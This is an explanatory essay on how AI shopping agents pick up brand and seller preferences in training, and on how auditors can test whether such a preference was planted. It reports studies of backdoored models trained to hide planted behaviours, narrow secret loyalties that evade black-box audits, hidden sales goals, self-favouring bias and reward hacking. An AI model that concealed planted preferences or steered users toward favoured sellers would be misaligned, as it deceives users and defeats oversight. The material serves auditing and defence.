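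### The influence of judge models

Developers often use another language model to decide which answers are better. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes this process for the Tulu model. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The top-rated answer became the preferred one in a training pair. If GPT-4o's ratings favor certain kinds of answers, Tulu could learn that preference from ratings of essays and computer code, then apply it when recommending shoes.

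Parikh tested whether preference optimization moves Tulu towards the brands recommended by GPT-4o, which rated the answers used in that training. He used categories in which GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one the pretrained Tulu model favours, and gave each version of Tulu a list containing both. Preference optimization moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to identify GPT-4o's brands using its current version, so they only approximate those the August 2024 version would have recommended when it rated the answers.

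The result fits the judge explanation but is weak evidence for it. The panel's models largely agree on which brand to pick, so a model that moves towards GPT-4o's brand is often moving towards the other models' choice too. The comparison brand was also always Tulu's early favourite, so any training that weakened this preference could shift Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand. A better test would compare GPT-4o's brand with one that a different judge prefers.

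OLMo's data allows only a rougher test. In half of its pairs, the better answer comes from Qwen 3 32B and the worse one from a much smaller model, with no judge involved. When Parikh treated Qwen as the teacher, the two OLMo models moved −4 and +3 points towards the brands Qwen favours, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Yet these models shifted the most towards the panel's picks. Copying a single teacher's favourites doesn't explain that shift, but the combined preferences of the judges might, since about a dozen of them were used for the other half of the pairs.

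Parikh cites two studies that make an indirect route more plausible. Cloud and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) found that models inherit traits of the models that generate their training data, and Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a generic preference dataset can give a model preferences. In *Distill to Detect*, a preference for Fanta passed between models through unrelated material, but the researchers arranged this deliberately. Nobody has shown that ordinary judging passes on a judge's favourite brands by accident.

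### Invented sellers and honest labels

Parikh studied models that others had trained, but Song and colleagues did the training themselves so they could control the training data. They wanted to know whether a model would come to favour a seller merely because that seller often had the better product.

The researchers paired real products found in response to the same shopping request, removed all traces of the original website, and attached the names of two invented sellers, such as Kelto and Varnis. One product in each pair met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other. The answer that chose this product was always marked better, whichever seller's name the product carried.

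The versions of the training data differed only in how often the better product carried the name of the target seller, Kelto, which was in 50%, 80% or 20% of pairs. The researchers counterbalanced the order of each pair. They trained three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, on 5,000 pairs in each version.

They then tested the models on new requests, with pairs of products that met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both sellers' names and in both positions. For the invented sellers, the table gives the range across the three models, with results averaged over three pairs of names. The last column shows a second experiment, in which Amazon was the target and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress was the rival.

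| How often the target had the better product in training | Invented target's share of equal products | Amazon's share of equal products |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | About 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

An inspector who checked the pairs in this data one by one would find that the better product won each time and that no answer praised Kelto. The preference came entirely from the pattern across pairs.

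The Amazon results also show that balanced data can remove a preference a model already has. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, all three models were close to neutral. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of pairs, they favoured the rival. The experiment doesn't show whether balanced data would also reduce the preference for Amazon in live search, where the agent sees many sites at once.

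Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tulu from before preference optimization, already chose Amazon in 58% to 63% of comparisons. Some of Tulu's preference for Amazon therefore came from an earlier stage of training, although preference optimization can also create a seller preference.

The test gives little evidence of how strong these learned preferences are, because it used only equal products and counted whichever choice had the higher probability, however small the difference. Song and colleagues didn't test whether a trained model would pay more at Kelto or accept a worse product from it.

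### Why the seller becomes a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes that answer right. Checking whether a rug is machine washable, the right size and under $50 takes several steps, and the model will sometimes get one wrong, but reading the seller's name is easy. If the name predicts the better product in 80% of training pairs, relying on it reduces the training loss when the model has misread the products.

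A simplified calculation shows how the data determines the direction of the preference. Suppose each training pair adds one unit of strength to every feature of the better answer and subtracts one from every feature of the worse answer. A feature that always accompanies the better answer, such as meeting more requirements, gains one unit per pair. Kelto's name gains a unit in 80% of pairs and loses one in 20%, so its average gain is 0.6 units per pair. With balanced data the average is zero, and if Kelto's name is in the better answer in only 20% of pairs, the average is −0.6.

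In real training, the adjustments shrink as the model gets more of the pairs right. A model that judged the products perfectly would no longer need the name. All three models still relied on the name after training, so they evidently never learned to judge the products perfectly, or did so too late to unlearn the shortcut.

The same process could explain part of the preference for Walmart and Amazon in live search. Song and colleagues found that agents tend to prefer sites whose results meet more requirements, the pattern from which a model would learn this shortcut. They caution that the correlation does not show what was in the models' training data.

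### Reinforcement learning in a shop

Developers now train shopping agents by reinforcement learning, and some methods could introduce the same imbalance. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training on real shopping sessions that ended in a purchase, with a reward based on the item bought. If many people bought Kestrel's stapler because a website put it at the top of the page, the agent could learn to recommend Kestrel even when the page lists the products in a different order.

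Simulated shops avoid that problem but have others. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), one version of the training starts by having a small model imitate 6,000 successful shopping sessions by GPT-4.1. The small model could pick up any preference GPT-4.1 has between equally good offers, because a session counts as successful whichever of those offers it ends with. A simulated market could also, by chance, give one shop the better offers in most tasks.

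Nobody appears to have published a direct test of that last possibility, though it would be simple to run one with Song and colleagues' design. Researchers would reward an agent for good purchases in a market where one invented shop has the better offer 80% of the time, then test it on equal offers with the shops' names swapped.

The closest evidence comes from *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a model chooses between tools rather than shops. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need a calculation in Python. In one run, every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. When the researchers later added this tag to school mathematics problems, the model searched the web for 40.1% of them, compared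 with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

The shortcut also appeared with another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, but only when at least 80% of the training questions carrying it needed a search. At 80%, the cue raised unnecessary searches on harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points, while at 70% it had no effect. If the same holds for shops, a modest imbalance in the training tasks would do no harm. But the researchers ran each condition only once, so the threshold could easily be different.

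The model developed the shortcut only for web search, which it had learned to use well, and not for Python, where it made little progress. That suggests an agent could become more prone to shortcuts as it gets better at shopping. The cue also had to resemble the tool, since tags associated with programming produced almost no extra searches, even when they accompanied the factual questions. Song and colleagues, by contrast, produced a preference with meaningless seller names, so this requirement may not apply to shops.

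Yang and colleagues point out that an unnecessary search often leaves the final answer correct, so a reward for correct answers does nothing to discourage it. Likewise, when two shops sell equally good staplers, an agent that always buys from the same one still earns the full reward. To discourage unnecessary tool use, the researchers had another model judge each use and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. An equivalent penalty for shopping agents would require a judge model without shop preferences of its own.

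Rewards can also favour particular products directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to recommend Amazon products. The reward was a score from a conventional recommender system, which predicts from a user's history how well each product suits that user. They split the score into two parts:

score for this user and product = the product's average score across users + this user's difference from that average

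Before this training, the model put 1,317 different beauty products first across 15,750 users. Afterwards, it put only 837 first. When the researchers rewarded the model with the average part alone, the number fell to 32. When they rewarded it with the user's difference alone, the number rose to 1,830. Random rewards left the number almost unchanged at 1,313, so reinforcement learning itself was not the cause.

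The recommender system also favored a wide range of products, putting 3,407 different ones first when it ranked them directly. A likely reason for the difference is that the language model can't always tell what a particular user wants. Suppose Kestrel's stapler scores 0.7 with everyone, while each of 20 specialist staplers scores 0.9 with one user in 20 and 0.3 with the rest. A specialist stapler chosen without knowing the user scores 0.33 on average, so recommending Kestrel's to everyone is safer, even though one of the specialist staplers would suit each user better.

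The usual measure of quality, the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the model's top ten, barely changed, falling from 8.5% to 8.4%. A developer who checked only this figure would not notice that hundreds of products had lost first place. Li and colleagues studied products rather than brands, and their model had only half a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in commercial agents. Research on this problem is also recent. In May 2026, *Echoes in Filter Bubble* still described popularity bias in recommenders trained by reinforcement learning as unanalysed.

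### Does training teach sound judgment?

The learned preferences could also be good advice, rather than the side effects assumed so far. The text used in pretraining includes product tests and complaints as well as advertisements, and preference optimization may simply teach the model to use that information when someone asks for help. Brooks specialises in running shoes, and Signal is a sensible answer for someone who cares about privacy. Monaco and colleagues also note that established brands often have higher consumer trust and better quality control.

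This explanation could still be right even though the preference data contains few brands. If the model already associates Brooks with expert advice, training it to give better answers in general could be enough to make it recommend Brooks more often. Even the preference for Kelto was partly reasonable. A shopper who had seen Kelto offer the better product in 4,000 of 5,000 cases could reasonably expect the same next time, particularly if the listings left something out. The expectation is wrong if the training tasks happened to overrepresent Kelto's good products, or if the shop has since got worse.

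But sound judgment of quality can't be the whole explanation. Pesto is no better than ketchup, and the request for a sauce didn't mention a dish that would suit one better. A careful adviser would also look for recent product tests, since product models and prices change. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web in all 42 categories but never did, yet it moved away from the commonly named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the panel does.

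Retraining Tulu on the same answers with a different judge would help to distinguish good advice from a bias learned in training. If the brands it favours changed with the judge, at most one set could be the best advice. If they stayed the same, the brands might be better, or the judges might share a bias.

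## Testing whether a preference was planted

An agent can come to favour a shop because that shop often had the better product in training, so finding that an agent favours Kestrel staplers doesn't show that anyone planted the preference. To show that, an auditor has to establish that the preference is larger than in ordinary models, that chance doesn't explain it, and that someone created it on purpose. Choice experiments can measure the preference and rule out chance, but evidence of purpose has to come from other sources, mostly the developer's own records.

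### Naming the beneficiary and the decision

Before collecting any data, the auditor writes down who would benefit from the suspected preference and which decision it would change. For example, Kestrel's owner would benefit if the agent chose a Kestrel stapler over an equally good Harrow one whenever the user named no brand. "The agent favours certain brands" is too vague, because almost any agent favours some brands. The auditor should also decide at this stage on the comparison models, the number of trials and the result that would count as suspicious. Otherwise, the auditor could easily notice that Merlin did well and only then think of a reason why Merlin's owner might have paid for the preference.

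Finke and Casper (2026) published such a plan before running the experiment reported in *Corporate Loyalty*. They suspected that AI models play down bad news about the companies that made them. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models from the same companies, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourably each model discussed each company. Because they had specified in advance that the possible beneficiary was the model's own developer, they needed only seven tests, one per company.

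### Removing the ordinary explanations

The auditor next removes the effects of known causes: merits, position, sellers' claims and operator instructions. Instructions are the hardest to rule out, because an outsider usually can't read them and models also promote products without being told to.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured how often models push an option with and without a sales goal. They gave 15 models everyday decisions with two options, such as whether an airline customer should take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. They asked each model 20 times without a sales goal and kept only the decisions on which it clearly preferred one option. Then they instructed it to promote the other option. Nine open models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. If half of all assistants had such a goal, about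 one in five of these pushes would come from an assistant without one (13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 54.1)).

Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from a conversation whether a push came from an instruction. They measured how often it scored a push with an instruction behind it higher than one without, so guessing would get 50%. It got 53% when the instruction told the assistant to hide its goal, and 84% when the training examples covered several styles of instruction. An auditor who can run the model without operator instructions doesn't need such a classifier.

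Even a full copy of the instructions may not reveal a planted preference, because a company can also adjust a model's word probabilities as it writes. Suppose a model's weights give Kestrel a 60% share, and the company's software multiplies Kestrel's odds by 1.56 before each choice, raising its share to 70%. An auditor couldn't distinguish this model from one whose weights give Kestrel 70%, however many questions they asked. Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that for any pattern of outputs a model could produce, some adjustment of the probabilities will produce it. He doesn't claim that any company does this. The auditor can rule out such an adjustment by running the same weights on separate computers, which requires either a public model or the developer's cooperation.

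The audit's software can also create a false preference. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the sponsored-flight experiments and found three faults in its own implementation that produced no error message. Each one moved a reported rate by tens of percentage points. A shift that size could easily be mistaken for a planted preference, so a second team should reproduce a suspicious result with its own code before anyone makes an accusation.

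### What to compare the model with

No single comparison is sufficient, because each one is blind to some kinds of planting.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers' models | Something specific to this developer or model | Planting in web text that all the developers use |
| An earlier version | The preference changed with the update | Planting before the earlier version |
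| Training checkpoints | The stage at which the preference appeared | Planting spread thinly across every stage |
| Invented brand names | The model relies on what it knows about the real name | Whether that knowledge came from reviews or from planting |
| Swapped labels | The name affects the choice, whatever the product | A preference for the brand's typical wording or design |

An earlier version of a model can serve as a baseline because it shares most of the new model's history. But a change in brand shares between versions doesn't by itself show that a preference was planted, because ordinary updates can also change brand shares a lot, as an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

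Checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training, allow a closer comparison. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested how well related models predict a finished model's sycophancy, its tendency to give in to a user's opinion. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the researchers listed the questions on which the finished model gave in most. Of the questions picked out using the model's own preceding stage, 90% were on that list, compared with at most 50% for a sibling model trained from the same base. The study didn't test brands, but if brand preferences behave similarly, a model's own checkpoints are a much better guide to what is normal for it than a sibling model is.

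Another problem with invented names is that a model may penalise any name it has never seen. Monaco and colleagues suggest also testing real brands founded after the model's training data ends. The model has learned nothing about these brands either, but it can find real information about them by searching the web. If it treated them much better than invented ones, part of the penalty would be specific to invented names.

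Swapping labels is the best test in the table of whether the name caused a choice. But it can't show how the model learned to respond to the name, so an accidental preference and a planted one would give the same result.

### An expected range for the next model

Comparing a model with other developers' models requires a standard for how much difference is too much. Song and colleagues published 12 seller scores, measured in percentage points relative to an average site. These can serve as a small baseline because none of the models they tested is known to have a planted preference.

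If ordinary scores roughly follow a bell curve, a thirteenth ordinary model should fall within this range 95% of the time:

expected range = mean ± 2.20 × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/12)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. The multiplier is 2.20 instead of the more familiar 1.96 because 12 scores give only a rough estimate of that spread. The square root allows for uncertainty in the mean.

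| Site | Mean score | Standard deviation | Expected range | Mean plus a planted 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 17.1 | 5.1 | 5 to 29 | 32 (outside) |
| Amazon | 13.3 | 9.3 | −8 to 35 | 28 (inside) |

These ranges are calculated from the published scores, and Song and colleagues do not report them. The same planted shift would stand out for Walmart but not for Amazon, because ordinary models disagree more about Amazon.

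A planted preference adds to a model's natural score, which may be far from the mean. Three of the 12 models score 11 for Walmart, so adding 15 points would bring them to 26, which is within the normal range. If the mean and standard deviation in the table are right, the same shift would push roughly 73% of ordinary models above the range for Walmart and roughly 25% above the range for Amazon.

Testing more models would help only a little, because it would make the estimate of ordinary variation more precise without reducing the variation itself. Even with an unlimited number of models and the same spread, the Amazon range would still be about −5 to 31, which includes a score of 28.

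A model without a planted preference can also fall outside the expected range. GPT-5.4-nano scores −6 for Amazon, while the range expected from the other 11 models is about −2 to 32. An auditor who compared it with those models would find an unusual bias against Amazon, though nothing suggests that anyone planted it. If the auditor tested 12 independent models this way, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

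The calculation also treats the models as independent draws, but some are related. Three are Qwen models and three are Llama models. Tulu-3-8B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B, and the two score almost identically, with 5 and 6 for Amazon and 11 and 12 for Walmart. If the 12 models were only as informative as six independent ones with the same mean and spread, the ranges would widen to about 3 to 31 for Walmart and −13 to 39 for Amazon. The planted Walmart score of 32 would then be barely outside the Walmart range.

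A suspect model's score is comparable only if the auditor measures it in the same way, with the same requests, search service and prompts.

### How many trials to run

A test needs enough trials to separate a preference from chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no preference, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Suppose the auditor expects a 50% share for Kestrel in a counterbalanced matched pair and wants to detect a share of 60%. The number of independent trials is:

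n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 194

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much single choices vary, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Detecting a share of 55% would take about 783 trials, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

Comparing two models takes more trials because both shares are uncertain. To distinguish a 60% share from a 50% share, the auditor needs about 387 trials on each model, or 774 in all.

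These figures apply only if the trials are independent, and repeating a question adds less information than asking a different one. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of repeats per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten questions, 20 repeats each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so 200 trials are equivalent to about 42 independent ones. For the same reason, Song and colleagues resampled whole requests rather than single comparisons when they calculated their margins of error.

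### Searching through hundreds of brands

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular brand might test every brand in a shop. With 500 brands and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about 25 would appear suspicious even if the agent had no preferences.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With 500 brands, each test has a risk of 0.01%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But detecting a 60% share now takes about 556 trials per brand instead of 194. Finke and Casper used Holm's version, which is slightly less strict. It compares the strongest result with the risk divided by seven, the next strongest with the risk divided by six, and so on.

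Song and colleagues chose a more lenient method, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported results. If an auditor used it with a 5% limit and listed 40 suspicious brands, about two of them would be false alarms on average.

None of these corrections separates planted preferences from ordinary ones. Song and colleagues tested 12 models on 12 common sites, and after the correction they still classified 110 of the 144 combinations as clear preferences for or against a site. An auditor who runs enough trials can detect a difference from neutral for almost any brand. It is better to test whether a brand falls outside its expected range, but this still flags some ordinary brands, because about 25 of every 500 will fall outside a 95% range.

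An auditor can get around this by using the wide search only to pick out a few brands, then testing those brands with new questions and new trials. A brand that stood out by chance will probably look ordinary the second time. A real preference will still show up even if nobody planted it, so the second test removes only results that arose by chance.

### Preferences that appear only in some conditions

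Someone who wanted to avoid detection could limit a preference to certain users or products. Suppose an agent recommends Kestrel 90% of the time to school offices, which make up 2% of requests, and 50% of the time to everyone else. The 40-point preference raises the overall average by only 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points. Detecting that shift from 50% to 50.8% would take roughly 30,700 trials, while an auditor who tested only school offices would need about a dozen.

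Testers who don't know which customers trigger the preference can divide the requests into 50 types of customer and test each type separately. After correcting for 50 tests, detecting a 40-point preference would take about 23 trials per type, or 1,150 in all. That is far fewer than 30,700, but it works only if one of the types matches the hidden condition. A preference that applied only to school offices in Norway asking in English would again be diluted by the other requests in its type.

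Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, similarly define a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable increase over a baseline in the probability of outputs that favour a particular party. The increase occurs only under a certain condition. Their main finding is that an audit that can only question a model may fail to detect such a loyalty. Applying this definition to shopping requires a baseline for each condition, which an overall average can't provide.

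Ordinary models also change their behavior with conditions such as the language of the question or the user's apparent wealth, so a preference that appears only for some users is not suspicious in itself. The auditor has to test the comparison models under the same conditions and look for a condition in which only the suspect model's behavior changes.

### How often auditors find planted behaviour

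Researchers can measure how well auditing works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking a separate auditor to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

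The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied fragments of text, which the suspect model continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examined a model's internal calculations generally did worse than the best prompt-based methods. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% for the hardest group of models to 51.3% for the easiest.

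The planted behaviour closest to brand promotion was subtle self-promotion, in which the model summarised information in ways that made itself look good. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditor found it reliably through ordinary conversation, because it appeared in everyday answers, but their text doesn't give a separate rate for it. None of the 14 behaviours favoured a consumer brand or a shop.

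Behaviour that depended on the user was harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. With a tool that made the suspect model write messages as if it were the user, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users often claimed to work for Anthropic, which revealed the condition to test. A shopping agent trained to favour Kestrel for school offices might be detected the same way, though nobody seems to have tried this.

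These rates can't be used as the chance of catching a planted brand preference. The auditor in the test had to identify a behaviour that could have been almost anything. An auditor who already suspects a preference for Kestrel only has to check for it, which should be easier. But the test allowed a generous ten guesses per run, and every model in it had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. This matters because ordinary models have so many preferences that a determined auditor will always find something.

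Confessions are also poor evidence, since an agent that says it was trained to sell Kestrel staplers may not have been. One of the tools altered models' internal states to make them more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The auditor's overall success fell to 22.3% because it followed false leads.

### Why an unusual preference does not show intent

A model's preference for its developer's own assistant is a good test case, because the developer has a motive to plant it and controls the training. Parikh found a 77-point gap between how often Anthropic's models and other developers' models recommend Claude. A gap that large is suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic trained the models to promote Claude.

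Alternatively, a model may favour whatever it identifies with. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that they were Kingo, a fictional assistant developed by a fictional company, Ramp AI. In word-association tests, the models then strongly associated good qualities with Ramp AI. Nobody could have planted a preference for an invented company, so telling a model its identity can be enough to make it favour its supposed maker. The tests did not measure whether this affects recommendations.

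If Anthropic's models stopped favouring Claude when told that they were a different assistant, the preference would depend on the identity they were given. But a developer that wanted to promote its products could have produced the same result by training the model to favour its own maker. If the models still favoured Claude, the cause would more likely be something they had learned about Claude by name, either from praise in the training data or from deliberate training. Neither result would show whether anyone intended the preference.

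Finke and Casper found a similar pattern in how models discuss bad news. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company more favourably than others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favourable to their own company and always unfavourable to the rest. All seven companies have a reason to protect their reputations, so motive alone doesn't predict which models favour their own company.

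Companies' public statements don't predict the bias either. OpenAI's published rules forbid its assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude opposes privileging the company's interests when helping users. Both companies' models still showed the bias. Finke and Casper found no comparable statements from Google or Alibaba, whose models didn't show it. A company may publish such a rule sincerely and fail to make its models follow it, so the mismatch isn't evidence of deceit.

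A bias toward a brand or seller has three possible origins: developers may have created it on purpose, they may have caused it without meaning to, or the model may have developed goals of its own. In a fourth case, between the first two, a developer might notice an accidental preference that benefits the company and decide to leave it. Such a preference is not planted in the strict sense, because nobody trained it in deliberately, but users would be no better off than if it were.

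A preference that many models share could also have been planted. If someone planted praise for Kestrel in web pages that many developers use for training, many models could favour it. The mean would then rise along with the scores, and no model would look unusual. One model's preference might also reach others because developers use each other's models to write and judge training data. The agreement of all 12 models on Walmart therefore doesn't rule out a shared, planted cause.

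### What training records and checkpoints add

To show that someone planted a preference, an auditor needs to trace it to a cause and then to a person's decision. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training helps find the cause. Suppose Kestrel's share stays at 50% through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then rises to 65% during preference optimization. The auditor can then ignore most of the training data and examine what the developer added at that stage.

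The timing doesn't prove much alone, since ordinary preference optimization also changed brand choices in the models that Parikh traced.

Training records allow a more direct search. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested how much they help an AI auditor recognise models deliberately fine-tuned to do harm. The auditor gave each model a risk score. The chance that it scored a harmful model above a harmless one was 56% when it could only question the models, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 85% when it could only read the training data.

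A more practical measure is the share of harmful models the auditor catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. That share was 1.4% with questions alone, 23.1% with training data alone and 56.2% with a full set of tools. If one model in 100 had been tampered with, only about 36% of the models flagged using the full set of tools would actually have been tampered with. The study concerned harmful behaviour, and a brand preference could be easier or harder to recognise in training data.

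Reading examples one by one may not reveal a planted preference, because the preference can come from the pattern across them, as it did with the invented sellers that Song and colleagues used. An auditor would have to count how often each brand or seller appears in the preferred answers and compare that with how often it deserved to appear. Even this comparison would miss a preference that spreads through unrelated text, like the one for Fanta in *Distill to Detect*.

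The most convincing test of cause is to repeat the training without the suspected data. The auditor starts from the last checkpoint before Kestrel's share rose, replaces the suspected batch with neutral data of the same size, and trains the model again. If the share stays at 50% without the batch and rises to 65% with it, the batch caused the preference. The auditor should train each version several times, since two runs on the same data may differ by chance. This would be expensive for a large commercial model, and only the developer, or someone with its permission, could do it.

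Even then, the reviews in the batch might have been collected in good faith and happened to praise Kestrel. Records of who supplied and approved the batch, what they asked for and whether anyone was paid could show intent. An instruction to a contractor to write examples in which Kestrel wins would be strong evidence. So would a grading guide that awarded extra points for recommending Kestrel, or messages showing that staff measured the effect on Kestrel's sales and asked for more. If the records show only that an engineer bought a general set of product reviews, there would be no good reason to call the preference planted, though it may be just as large and just as harmful to users.
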